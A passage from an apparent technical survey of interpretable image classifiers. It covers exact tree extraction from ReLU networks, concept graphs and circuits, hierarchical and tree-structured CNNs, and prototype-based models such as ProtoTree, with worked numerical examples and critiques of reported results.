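Pruning makes exact trees easier to compute. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) had already converted ReLU networks into exact trees, but their size grew exponentially. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) build only the branches that at least one training example reaches, so the tree can't have more leaves than there are training examples. Their algorithm, RENTT, finds these branches by recording which ReLUs are on for each example.

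On three small tabular datasets, the older algorithm's running time rose roughly with the nineteenth power of the number of hidden neurons, and RENTT's rose with a power between 1.3 and 1.5. Monke and colleagues extrapolate that, for a network of 10,000 neurons, RENTT would take 3 to 30 minutes and the older algorithm about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. Memory is the tighter limit, since RENTT would need an estimated 31 to 630 GB. The convolutional layers of VGG-16 have over 1,300 times as many neurons as that network, and Monke and colleagues acknowledge that image tasks may still be infeasible.

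A pruned tree is exact only for the on/off patterns of neurons that occurred in the data used to build it. RENTT can add a branch for a new pattern, but identifying the pattern requires running the network. New patterns would be the norm with images, since Mouton and Davel found that nearly every training image had its own pattern in a first layer of just 100 neurons. With millions of neurons, practically every training image would have its own leaf, and the tree would become a list of those images, each with its own formula.

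Monke and colleagues accept that trees with so many inputs per node may be too complex to understand, and instead use them to measure how much each input matters. The weighted sum in a leaf shows exactly how much each input contributes to the output for examples that reach that leaf. They average these contributions over regions or whole datasets, and find that popular methods for estimating feature importance, such as LIME and SHAP, often give different results. Only RENTT gave the correct result in cases where it was known in advance.

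This is a useful check on other methods, but for a single image it is close to the sum of gradients times activations that Zhang and colleagues started from, computed at the pixels instead of the last convolutional layer. It gives a number for every pixel but doesn't show whether the network detected fur, a wheel or a patch of grass in its intermediate steps. A chain of rules is at least meant to name those steps.

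### Linking concepts without yes-or-no rules

Several methods keep the intermediate steps without requiring them to form a classifier. They produce a graph in which each node is a pattern in some layer, and each link shows how strongly a pattern in one layer is associated with a pattern in the next.

Zhang and colleagues (2018) build an explanatory graph from a trained network by splitting each filter into several part patterns, so a filter active for both heads and feet gets a node for each. Links connect patterns in neighbouring layers that tend to be active together at a consistent distance. For example, an eye pattern might link to a head pattern that usually appears slightly below it. Their test, which checked whether each node matched the same part of the object across new images, gives good evidence that the nodes are consistent, but not that the network needs the lower-layer pattern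 to produce the higher-layer one.

*Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation* (Konforti et al., 2020) uses clusters instead of parts. It models the activity in each chosen layer as a mixture of Gaussian clusters and estimates transition probabilities between the clusters of consecutive modelled layers. It then selects the nodes and paths that best account for a prediction, for a whole class or a single image. The graph for one image can therefore resemble a path through a tree, but with several parallel routes.

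A probability of this kind measures how often two things occur together, so it can be high even when one has no effect on the other. Suppose a later filter computes max(0, f − 1), where f is the activation of a fur filter. Ten photos show five dogs on grass, one dog indoors, one car on grass and three cars on a road. If f is 2 for every dog and 0 for every car, the later filter is on for all six dogs, and so in five of the six photos with grass. A graph of co-occurrences would therefore link it to the grass filter with a strength of 0.83, even though the grass filter has no effect on it.

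The Visual Concept Connectome (Kowal et al., 2024) measures influence instead. It finds concepts in several layers by clustering image regions with similar activations. To measure the link between two concepts, it uses gradients to test whether a small step towards the earlier concept would move the later layer's activations closer to the later concept, and counts how often this happens across images. In the example, a step towards "grass" changes nothing, so the link from "grass" disappears.

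Gradients can also miss influences, because they describe only small changes. Suppose a filter computes max(0, f − r), where r comes from a filter that suppresses it. If f is 2 and r is 3, the output is 0, and a small change in r leaves it at 0, so the gradient assigns r no influence. But setting r to 0 would raise the output to 2, so r is what keeps the filter off. Ablation finds this link, but it requires running the network again for every link tested.

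Circuit research works directly with the weights. A circuit is the part of a network that computes one chosen feature, such as the output of a filter that responds to circles. Early studies traced circuits by hand, comparing pictures of what each filter responds to with the weights that connect the filters. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) automates the search. Each filter has one grid of weights per incoming feature map, and the method removes the grids that matter least to the target feature while trying to keep the feature's response the same. A convolutional layer of VGG-16 with 512 filters and 512 incoming maps has 262,144 such grids, so a readable circuit has to drop nearly all of them.

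The same method can preserve a feature's response to only some images. For a filter with several meanings, this gives one circuit per meaning. The method also separated a circle detector into a part that excites it and a part that inhibits it. Co-occurrence can't distinguish excitation from inhibition, gradients can miss the difference, and a rule can express it only crudely, by requiring a condition to be off.

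Circuits have the advantage of a built-in test. If the feature still responds in the same way after all other weights are removed, the remaining weights are sufficient to produce that response. As with the activations that Hada and colleagues kept in VGG16, this doesn't prove that the weights are necessary. Removing the circuit and keeping the rest of the network would test that.

Unlike a tree, these graphs don't send an image down a definite path, so they make no prediction of their own and have no fidelity to measure. Most links also have intermediate strengths, so the picture depends on the cutoff for leaving out weak ones. However, the graphs don't have to treat each filter as either on or off, a step that causes much of the accuracy loss in *ERIC* and the M-of-N rules, and an error in one link doesn't make the others wrong.

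The two approaches could also be combined. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán's tree tests 32 activations to separate sneakers from bags, and a circuit could be extracted for each one. The tree would keep its definite path and measured accuracy, and the circuits would replace the density maps, which show where in the image an activation responds but not what it responds to. An explanation with 32 circuits for one node would be long, but much shorter than one that traced all 400 activations in the layer.

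## Training the convolutional layers themselves as a tree

Explaining an ordinary network layer by layer takes many steps, and each can introduce errors. The alternative is to build the hierarchy into the network before training, so that it is part of the computation. In the simplest designs, every image passes through the same filters, and extra classifiers on the early layers predict broad classes. In others, the network branches, and different images pass through different filters.

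### Broad classes early, single classes late

*B-CNN* (Zhu and Bain, 2017) adds classifiers partway through an ordinary convolutional network. Its smaller network for CIFAR-10 has eight convolutional layers. A branch after the fourth layer predicts "animal" or "transport", a branch after the sixth predicts a narrower group such as "pet", and the usual output after the eighth predicts the class. Each branch is a few fully connected layers with a softmax. Zhu and Bain chose the groups by hand.

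The loss adds up the cross-entropy at the three levels:

L = A₁ · CE(broad) + A₂ · CE(middle) + A₃ · CE(class).

The weights always sum to 1, but they shift from broad to fine over the 60 passes through the training data:

| From pass | A₁ (broad) | A₂ (middle) | A₃ (class) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the network gives a photo of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "animal", 0.6 for "pet" and 0.3 for "cat". The low probability for "cat" contributes 10% of the loss at the start of training and 88% from pass 20. A branch's loss can only adjust the layers before that branch, so the first four layers initially learn mostly to separate animals from transport.

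Zhu and Bain compared each network with the same network without branches. The larger one is VGG16, which they fine-tuned from existing ImageNet weights.

| Network and dataset | Without branches | With branches |
|---|---|---|
| Eight layers, CIFAR-10 | 82.35% | 84.41% |
| Eight layers, CIFAR-100 | 51.00% | 57.59% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 87.96% | 88.22% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 62.92% | 64.42% |

The gains are much smaller for VGG16, probably because its early layers had already learned useful features. Zhu and Bain stopped training after at most 80 passes and acknowledge that the networks may not have finished learning, so part of the gain may come from faster learning.

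The branches alone did not raise accuracy. With the three weights fixed at about a third each, the eight-layer network reached 82.19% on CIFAR-10, slightly less than without branches. The gain must therefore come from the schedule, which gives the broad branches no weight in the second half of training. The branches then stop learning while the convolutional layers beneath them keep changing, so their predictions may become less accurate. Zhu and Bain report the accuracy of the broad levels only for the fixed weights (96.26% for animal or transport and 86.74% for the middle level), not for the more accurate network trained with the schedule.

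Three separate classifiers produce the labels in a prediction such as "animal, pet, cat", even though the labels look like a path through a tree. Deleting the two branches that predict the broader labels after training would leave every class prediction unchanged.

### Imposed hierarchies and found ones

A network trained to separate animals from transport at its fourth layer may do so only because it was trained on those labels. One could test this by training the same branches on an ordinary network without changing its filters, as Alain and Bengio did with their probes. If the branches were about as accurate, the grouping was already available at that layer, whereas much lower accuracy would mean that the training imposed it. Zhu and Bain did not run this comparison. Alsallakh and colleagues found that early layers of ordinary classifiers already separate broad groups quite well, so training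 with the branches may not have changed much for animals and transport. It is less certain that ordinary classifiers already separate a group such as "pet" at those layers.

Zhu and Bain also built a tree for MNIST by grouping digits that look similar, such as 0 and 6. They did not try arbitrary groups, so their experiments don't show whether the choice of groups matters or whether any easier task early in training would help.

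A less arbitrary approach takes the groups from a trained network. *Visual Tree Convolutional Neural Network in Image Classification* (2019) groups classes that an ordinary network often confuses with one another, then trains a branched network on those groups. However, confusions at the output don't show which layer separates the groups. Li and colleagues describe a method by Xue and colleagues that looks for relationships between classes in each layer of a trained network. The method uses these to choose the layer where specialised branches should begin, then trains the branched network to imitate the original. The resulting hierarchy has some basis in the original network, although the filters in the branches are new.

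### When the levels disagree

Because the classifiers are separate, they can contradict each other. *Hierarchical Classification for Improved Histopathology Image Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a tissue image labeled "cancer" at the broad level and "chronic gastritis" at the fine level. *Hierarchy-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that most hierarchical methods treat the levels independently, which often causes such inconsistencies.

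The usual way to make the levels agree is to add a term to the loss. *Cross-Hierarchical Bidirectional Consistency Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Classification* (2025) compares the levels' predictions in both directions. If the fine classifier gives dog 0.5, cat 0.2 and truck 0.3, it implies a probability of 0.7 for "animal". If the broad classifier gives "animal" only 0.4, the loss penalises the difference. The method also spreads the broad probabilities over the fine classes and compares the result with the fine classifier's predictions.

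Making a model's predictions more consistent can make them less accurate. *Clinically-Grounded Hierarchical Classification for Consistent Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2026) trains a model to predict findings at three levels. Its consistency score was 64.9% with no consistency terms and 78.7% with only a strict rule, but the strict rule weakened predictions at the finest level. Their AUC (a measure of ranking, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.837 with the strict rule, compared with 0.848 for a compromise that scored 74.3% for consistency.

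Even perfectly consistent predictions across levels wouldn't show that the network predicts "dog" because it first detected an animal, since the loss can make two classifiers agree without either one using the other's output.

### Growing a tree of convolutional layers

The network needs routing for the broad decision to affect the fine one. *HD-CNN* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2014), an early step in this direction, uses one classifier for broad categories and separate classifiers for the hard distinctions within them. Zhu and Bain criticise it for having only one broad level and for requiring its parts to be trained separately first.

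Tanno, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Neural Trees*, go further and let training decide the shape of the tree. Their trees have three kinds of parts:

- an edge carries a transformation, such as two convolutional layers with ReLUs;
- an inner node has a router, a small convolutional network that outputs the probability of going left;
- a leaf has a linear classifier over all the classes.

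(The paper calls the transformations "transformers", but they have nothing to do with the attention-based networks of that name.)

Training starts with one transformation and one classifier. At each leaf, the algorithm tries splitting the leaf by adding a router and two new classifiers, and deepening it by adding another transformation and a new classifier. It trains only the new parts each time, then measures the loss on images held out from training. It keeps the change that gives the lower loss, or leaves the leaf as it is if neither change beats the lowest loss so far. Once no leaf can be improved, it trains the whole tree together, which Tanno and colleagues call refinement.

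The branches of a new split use the same features at first. They develop their own filters only if the algorithm later deepens them.

### One photo in a small tree

Suppose a tree for CIFAR-10 has two routers and three leaves, and its input is a photo of a truck. The root transformation turns the photo into 128 feature maps. The first router applies its own convolutional layers to those maps, averages each resulting map, and assigns a probability of 0.05 to the left edge, where most natural objects go, and 0.95 to the right edge. Only the right edge has another transformation, which produces new maps. The second router uses these maps to assign a probability of 0.9 to the leaf that receives mostly road vehicles and 0.1 to the leaf that receives mostly ships and planes.

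| Leaf | Probability of reaching it | Truck | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly natural objects | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mostly road vehicles | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Mostly ships and planes | 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

With soft routing, the prediction is the average of the leaves' answers, weighted by these probabilities:

p(truck) = 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.855 × 0.80 + 0.095 × 0.40 = 0.727.

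Hard routing follows a single path, to the road-vehicle leaf, and gives "truck" 0.80.

If the second router had wrongly sent the truck to the leaf for ships and planes, the classifier there would still have predicted "truck", with a probability of 0.40. In a neural-backed tree with hard routing, a wrong turn always produces a wrong class because each leaf holds only one class. Here a wrong route can still lead to the right class, so the route is a weaker explanation of the prediction.

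### Accuracy and size

These are results on CIFAR-10, with three trees built from different modules and a fourth that starts from the filters of a trained convolutional network:

| Model | All leaves | Single path | Parameters | Parameters on a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree C | 90.69% | 90.66% | 0.7 million | 0.5 million |
| Tree B | 90.85% | 90.82% | 0.9 million | 0.6 million |
| Tree A | 91.69% | 91.68% | 1.4 million | 1.0 million |
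| Tree A, pre-trained filters | 93.28% | 93.26% | 1.3 million | 0.8 million |
| All-CNN (no routing) | 91.29% | – | 1.4 million | – |
| ResNet-110 (no routing) | 93.57% | – | 1.7 million | – |

Wan and colleagues use the 93.28% figure in their comparison with neural-backed trees, so that figure includes the benefit of a network trained beforehand. Their own ResNet18 tree reached 94.82%, but with more than eight times as many parameters. They also mistakenly mark the adaptive tree as having "pure" leaves, meaning one class per leaf, when every leaf distinguishes among all ten classes.

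Following a single path lowers accuracy by at most 0.03 points here, compared with almost 3 points for the neural-backed ResNet18 tree on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 is harder, but Tanno and colleagues' routers are also much more decisive, with most probabilities close to 0 or 1. The single path therefore explains nearly completely where the prediction came from.

### How much the routing does

Removing the routers from tree A, so that the algorithm can only deepen it, lowers accuracy from 91.69% to 90.71%. Removing the transformations instead, which are the convolutional layers along the edges, lowers it to 60.71%. Almost all of the accuracy thus depends on these layers, and choosing between edges adds about a point (up to 2.3 points in the smaller trees). Even this may overstate the benefit of routing, since All-CNN has no routers and comes within 0.4 points of tree A at the same size.

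Images also appear to share most of their computation. All of tree A takes 254 million operations per image, and a single path takes 243 million. If the second figure is an average over images, a typical image skips only 11 million operations. Two images then differ in at most about 22 million operations on average, so they share at least 91% of the tree's arithmetic. The route an image takes doesn't explain this shared part, which is the same for a photo of a frog and a photo of a truck.

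The branches do specialise, however, so the leaves are not interchangeable. Tanno and colleagues intervened by taking each image's prediction from the leaf it was least likely to reach. These predictions were right for 25.7% of CIFAR-10 images in tree A, 10.3% in tree B and 2.5% in tree C, where guessing would give 10%.

On MNIST, routing also helped a very small tree. With about 8,000 parameters on an average path, the tree had an error of 1.68%. When Tanno and colleagues took one of its paths and added filters until it was the same size, the error was 3.55%.

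### What the splits separate

The trees learned their splits without being given any groups of classes. In one CIFAR-10 tree, one router separated natural objects from man-made ones, and another separated road vehicles from other vehicles. These descriptions are based on the mix of classes on each side of a split, so, as in neural-backed trees, they may not match what the router responds to. Tanno and colleagues didn't test the splits with new classes or changed backgrounds, and they warn that the best hierarchy for a task need not match human intuition.

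The hierarchy also depends on how training goes. In one tree, refinement made the routers so decisive that the chance of reaching one leaf fell to 0.09%, which effectively removed a branch. When the algorithm stopped training new parts after one pass without improvement, the tree stopped growing early and reached only about 80% accuracy on the held-out images, compared with 91% when it waited for five passes.

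Chance had a larger effect in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 trees, which had a fixed class distribution at each leaf. One tree split the classes into partly meaningful groups, such as natural objects. Another tree with the same architecture but different starting weights produced no group they could name, and it was less accurate. When they allowed classifiers at the leaves and removed rarely used branches, the tree often shrank to a single branch, which is an ordinary network. This was the most accurate model they tried. Tanno and colleagues' results are more favorable to routing, but neither study suggests that training for accuracy reliably produces a readable hierarchy.

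### A fixed tree for similar species

In *Attention Convolutional Binary Neural Tree for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization*, Ji, Wen and colleagues (2019) fix the shape of the tree in advance. They keep the first ten convolutional layers of VGG-16 and add a tree with three routers and four leaves. Convolutional modules on the edges combine several receptive-field sizes and give more weight to useful feature maps. The model always averages the predictions of all four leaves.

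On 200 bird species, the tree reached 87.8%, compared with 82.2% for VGG-16 alone. Most of this improvement was available from a single path, since the individual leaves scored between 85.8% and 87.0% and averaging them added only 0.8 points to the best one. This is probably because the loss trains every leaf to classify every image, regardless of the routing. Such a loss does little to make the leaves specialise in particular species, unlike in Tanno and colleagues' trees.

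Ji and colleagues argue that the leaves specialise in regions of the image instead. In their heat maps, one leaf concentrates on the head, two on the wings and tail, and one on the background. Yet the background leaf must also be at least 85.8% accurate, so either the surroundings are a very good clue to the species or the heat maps don't show much of what that leaf uses. Accuracy fell to 85.5% in a deeper tree with eight leaves, some of which highlighted almost the same regions.

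### The networks inside the nodes

A tree fitted to a network afterwards can differ from it, but when the network itself follows a single path, fidelity is 100% by construction. Switching an image to the other branch also changes what the network computes. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) calls tree-shaped networks interpretable and still uses Adaptive Neural Trees as its example.

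The path shows the user which way a photo went at each router, but not what in the photo sent it there. Based on its layer sizes, a router in tree A has about 295,000 parameters, compared with 512 weights at a node of the neural-backed ResNet18 tree. Li and colleagues describe each router's decision as the work of "a small black box". The transformations between routers are just as opaque. Still, a router has only one output and a narrow task, so it may be easier to study by ablation or by extracting a circuit than a whole classifier.

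One way to make routers readable is to simplify them. *Taxonomic Networks* (2025) trains a gate and a classifier at every node, with a penalty that stops the gates from sending every image the same way. For Fashion MNIST, one can draw each gate's weights as a picture, next to the average of the images that reach the node. A gate that takes a weighted sum of pixels can work for small, centred pictures of clothes, but would probably fail on ordinary photographs, where the object may be anywhere.

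*Dynamic sparsity in tree-structured feed-forward layers at scale* (2026) also draws its routes as lines that divide a checkerboard into regions. This is possible because each input is just two coordinates. An image has thousands of values, so nobody could draw the equivalent regions.

*Evaluating Hierarchy-Aware Deep Learning for the Recognition of Tironian Notes* (2026), on an ancient Roman shorthand, trains a classifier at every node of a tree built by clustering. The model can follow the best branch at each node, or keep several candidate paths and choose among them at the end (beam search). Like soft routing, beam search makes an early mistake less harmful but the explanation longer.

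Replacing the convolutional layers with a vision transformer has not removed the problem. The chest X-ray study compares its own model with two hierarchical vision transformers, Hier-ViT and H-CAST, and both scored lower. ViT-NeT puts a tree after a vision transformer, but *ProtoPFormer* (2022) objects that it uses the transformer only to extract features and gets its interpretability mainly from the tree. The transformer layers before that tree are as opaque as the convolutional layers before a neural-backed decision tree.

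## Trees and hierarchies built on visual prototypes and concepts

A router made of convolutional layers sends a photo left or right, but the user can't see what in the photo it responded to. A tree can make its tests visible if each node stores an example, called a prototype, and checks whether any part of the photo resembles it. The user can then compare the prototype with the photo.

### A tree of image patches

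*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) attaches such a tree, called a ProtoTree, to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet50. The method builds on ProtoPNet, a 2019 network by Chaofan Chen and colleagues that compares each image with ten prototypes per class and adds up the weighted similarities. For 200 bird species, a ProtoPNet uses 2,000 prototypes in every prediction, while a ProtoTree checks about eight.

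ResNet50 reduces a 224×224 photo to a 7×7 grid. An extra convolution then shortens the vector in each cell to 256 numbers for birds or 128 for cars, and a prototype p is a vector of the same length. The node finds the cell whose vector z* is nearest to p and sends the image right with probability

P(right) = exp(−‖z* − p‖),

where ‖z* − p‖ is the ordinary Euclidean distance. Going right means that the prototype is present in the image, and going left means that it is absent.

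Suppose a node's prototype is a red throat with p = (0.9, 0.1, 0.8), and the grid has only four cells.

| Cell | Vector | Distance from p |
|---|---|---|
| Throat | 0.8, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.22 |
| Wing | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Branch | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Sky | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 1.16 |

The throat cell is nearest to p, so the image goes right with probability exp(−0.22) = 0.80. If a leaf hid the throat and moved that cell's vector far from p, the wing would be nearest and the probability would fall to 0.49. With hard routing, the image would then go left.

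With hard routing, the node checks whether any cell lies within a distance of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 of the prototype. This test is neither axis-aligned nor oblique. The condition is strict for birds, because each vector has 256 numbers between 0 and 1, so two vectors can be up to 16 apart.

Each leaf holds probabilities for all the classes, and soft routing averages them. Training adjusts the filters and prototypes together. Nauta and colleagues then replace each prototype with the nearest vector from a training image, so that the displayed patch corresponds to the exact vector the node uses. On bird images, this moved the prototypes by only 0.002 on average, and accuracy stayed at 82.2%.

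They also prune the tree. Most leaves end up with either nearly all their probability on one class or almost equal probabilities for all classes. Because the second kind doesn't help identify the class, they remove any leaf where no class has a probability above 0.01, along with the nodes that lead only to such leaves. This changed accuracy by less than 0.02 points.

| | 200 bird species | 196 types of car |
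|---|---|---|
| Prototypes before pruning | 511 | 2,047 |
| Prototypes after pruning | 202 | 195 |
| ProtoTree accuracy | 82.2% | 86.6% |
| ProtoPNet accuracy | 79.2% | 86.1% |
| Five ProtoTrees averaged | 87.2% | 91.5% |
| Best opaque network in their comparison | 87.5% | 93.8% |

ProtoTree's lead over ProtoPNet may come partly from the backbone. The ProtoPNet figures are for the smaller ResNet34, while the ProtoTree for birds started from a ResNet50 trained on photos of plants and animals. Averaging five trees is nearly as accurate as opaque networks on birds, but the user then has to read five paths with up to 45 prototypes in total.

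Hard routing, which follows only the path to the most probable leaf, loses almost no accuracy here. It reaches 82.19% on birds and agrees with soft routing on 99.9% of test images. The path has 8.3 nodes on average and never more than nine. Some of those nodes, though, represent the absence of a feature. One path identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye. The user can check the chest and the wing against places in the photo, but no place in the photo corresponds to the missing stripe.

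Backgrounds can also become prototypes. In one tree, a green leaf separates gray catbirds from black terns, which the training photos usually show against sky or water. Nauta and colleagues reasonably count this as an advantage because it exposes a bias. A neural-backed tree could depend on the same leaf while showing only the names of bird groups.

### Disputes over the displayed patch

The advantage depends on whether the user can tell from the patch what the node matched. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always clear why their model rates an image as so similar to a prototype. The distance adds up differences over all 256 numbers, so users can't tell from it whether the colour, the shape or something else produced the match. They also found that prototypes near the root, which every image passes, are sometimes harder to interpret than those near the leaves.

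The displayed rectangle may also leave out part of what the node used. It marks one cell of the 7×7 grid after the grid is enlarged to the size of the photo. Going by ResNet50's layer sizes, that cell's receptive field is over 400 pixels wide, wider than the photo itself. The region that drives the cell's value is usually smaller, but it can still extend beyond the rectangle.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*. They argue that its explanations make sense only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They trained three ProtoPNets with different backbones on the bird photos and found high scores for patches that look different to people, as well as low scores for patches that look alike.

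In the first experiment, they took a correctly classified photo in which the network had matched a prototype to a sensible place, such as a head prototype to a bird's head. They then searched for noise that would lower the similarity there and raise it somewhere else. No pixel could change by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels, which is too little for people to notice. In one example, the noise made the network match a head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the real head, but the network still predicted the right species.

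The scores were clearly high. ProtoPNet's similarity score for a cell at distance d from the prototype is log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a small positive constant. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a score of 4 as very high, which requires a distance below 0.02.

They did not test ProtoTrees, but a ProtoTree node uses only the distance to the nearest cell, not the cell's location. If similar noise moved the match from the throat to the stomach, the image could still follow the same path to the same class. The user would see "red throat: present" with a rectangle around the stomach.

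Somebody has to design such noise, and small changes can also mislead ordinary networks, so we can conclude little about everyday use from this experiment. In a second, more realistic experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the photos of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files and trained new ProtoPNets on the mixed set. Such a mix could arise by accident when a dataset combines several sources. They then tested the networks on photos of the compressed species, with and without compression. The two versions look nearly the same to a person, but without compression the score of the best-matching prototype dropped sharply, and accuracy fell too.

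The networks had evidently learned to use compression artifacts to identify the species. The explanation still showed part of a bird, so no user could have guessed from it that compression mattered. In a ProtoTree, saving a photo in another format could cause a drop of this kind and send the photo down a different branch.

Hoffmann and colleagues use their results to call for caution, but don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general. They found that adversarial training (training on images with such noise) and data augmentation make the matches more robust but lower accuracy. Nauta and colleagues suggest stating whether colour or shape mattered most for each prototype, or showing a cluster of patches instead of one. Either would make a prototype less ambiguous, but stating whether colour or shape mattered most would not have revealed the JPEG compression.

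Other researchers have changed how the prototypes are learned. *MCPNet* (Wang, Wang and Chiu, 2024) cites PIP-Net as a network designed to bring prototypes closer to human perception.

### Shared features instead of stored patches

Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) avoid prototypes in *CHiQPM*, partly because people often can't predict which patches a prototype network will rate as similar. They also doubt that a very deep tree is easy to interpret. Their model represents each class with five features from a shared pool of 50.

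Training starts with an ordinary network, such as ResNet50. An optimisation step then selects 50 of its 2,048 penultimate-layer features and assigns exactly five to each class. This step makes many similar classes share four of their five features, so a single feature separates them. The network then trains further with these assignments fixed. A class's score is the sum of its five feature activations.

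The hierarchy is over classes, and the model builds a new one for each image. It sorts the features of every class by how active they are in that image. Level n of the hierarchy contains all classes whose n most active features are the same, in the same order, as those of the predicted class. One of the paper's examples is a bronzed cowbird whose red eye is barely visible. With invented features and numbers, and three features per class instead of five, it might look like this:

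| Class | Features and activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bronzed cowbird | black body 5, glossy neck 3, red eye 0.4 | 8.4 |
| Shiny cowbird | black body 5, glossy neck 3, dark eye 0.2 | 8.2 |
| Crow | black body 5, heavy beak 1, long legs 0.5 | 6.5 |

Level 1 contains all three birds, level 2 the two cowbirds, and level 3 only the bronzed cowbird. The user can see that the last step depends on very little evidence, 0.4 against 0.2. The model can therefore stop at level 2 and answer "one of these two cowbirds".

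Norrenbrock and colleagues use conformal prediction to decide where to stop. It sets the stopping rule on separate images so that the resulting group of classes includes the true one at a chosen target rate. The groups are competitive in size with those of standard methods, as they claim, but only at modest targets. For birds, their groups average 1.22 classes at a target of 88%, compared with 1.16 for the best standard method they tested. At 95%, the averages are 9.05 and 2.41.

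With a single predicted class, the model comes close to an ordinary network. ProtoPool in the table is another prototype network.

| Model | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| CHiQPM | 85.3% | 91.9% | 75.3% |
| PIP-Net | 82.0% | 86.5% | – |
| ProtoPool | 79.4% | 87.5% | – |

The features also match human descriptions better. The bird dataset has labels for attributes such as eye colour. With an extra loss term, the score for matching these attributes rose from 3.0 to 3.8, the share of features active in an image fell from 39.9% to 22.3%, and accuracy did not change. Another score measures whether classes that a model represents similarly also have similar attributes. CHiQPM scored 75.0, compared with 13.9 for ProtoPool and 6.7 for PIP-Net.

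These improvements don't settle the dispute over what an explanation shows. The main experiments had no human participants and did not repeat the JPEG test. Users still rely on heat maps to learn what a feature responds to, and a heat map on a bird's eye could hide a dependence on compression just as a patch could. CHiQPM also uses only the final feature maps, so it doesn't explain how earlier layers detect a red eye.

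### Prototypes from several layers

MCPNet, by Wang and colleagues, has prototypes at several layers to explain the low and middle layers as well. It classifies an image by comparing the image's full list of prototype responses with the average list for each class, instead of using a fully connected final layer.

They divide a layer's feature maps into equal segments, each intended for one concept. A loss based on centred kernel alignment, a measure of how similar two sets of activations are, makes the segments less alike. At each position in an image, a segment has a short vector of activations. The segment's prototype is the main direction of these vectors over the whole dataset (the first principal component), with longer vectors counting for more. An image's response to a prototype is the highest cosine similarity between the prototype and the segment's vector at any position, rescaled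 to between 0 and 1.

Wang and colleagues treat the responses from all layers as a distribution d. For each class they average the distributions of its training images to get c, and they choose the class with the smallest Jensen–Shannon divergence:

J = ½ Σ [dᵢ ln(dᵢ/mᵢ) + cᵢ ln(cᵢ/mᵢ)], with mᵢ = (dᵢ + cᵢ)/2.

Training lowers J between an image and its own class and raises it for other classes until it reaches a set margin.

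The sum has one term for each prototype, and no term is ever negative. Adding up the terms by layer therefore shows how much each layer contributes to the difference between an image and a class. Here is an invented photo of a zebra, with responses scaled to add up to 1:

| Layer | Prototype | Photo | Zebra average | Horse average | Term in J for horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | stripes | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.0262 |
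| Early | brown coat | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.0262 |
| Late | hooves | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0002 |
| Late | mane | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0002 |

The divergence is 0.001 for zebra and 0.053 for horse, so the network predicts zebra. The early layer accounts for 99% of the difference from horse. An explanation based only on the late layer would list hooves and a mane, which the two animals share.

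This goes further into the network than a ProtoTree, because the early prototypes take part in the decision. Patches from early layers are also easier to trust, since their receptive fields are small and the picture can't leave out much of the input they depend on. Wang and colleagues report accuracy comparable to ordinary networks, and better results than other methods on new classes with few examples.

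But MCPNet only lists the layers side by side. It doesn't show whether the stripes helped to produce a later prototype, a kind of link that concept graphs across layers are meant to find. It also doesn't show the computation before each prototype. And because cosine similarity ignores strength, a faint pattern of activations (0.3, 0.1) gets the same response as a strong one (6, 2).

In *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks*, Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras (2024) go through the layers in order. Their network, ExplaiNet, has a separate model that predicts the class at each of several levels. They add a step that multiplies each activation by 1 plus its softmax value among the filters at the same position. Activations of 3, 1 and 0 become 5.5, 1.1 and 0, so the strongest filter stands out more.

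They then discard the activations and keep only the ranking of the filters, for example filter 7, then 2, then 11. An algorithm that biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA groups these rankings into at most 96 motifs per level. For each level, a simple probabilistic classifier (naive Bayes) predicts the class from which motifs occur in the image. Another test predicts each motif from the motifs of the level before. These are the results on MNIST for a network that is itself 99.58% accurate:

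| Level | Same class as the network | Motifs predicted correctly from the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | – |
| 2 | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 17.3% | 70.0% |
| 4 | 17.9% | 92.4% |
| 5 | 53.0% | 88.9% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 98.7% |
| 7 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 69.3% |

At the first two levels, the motifs predict the digit no better than always guessing the same one. The classifier receives only whether a motif occurs, not where, and losing position does the most damage in early layers, as it did in *ERIC*. The first levels very probably contain enough information to recognise most MNIST digits, since Alain and Bengio's probe could do so from the raw pixels. The motifs leave out too much of this information for the table to support Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras's conclusion that the presence of a particular feature at these levels isn't a cause of the prediction.

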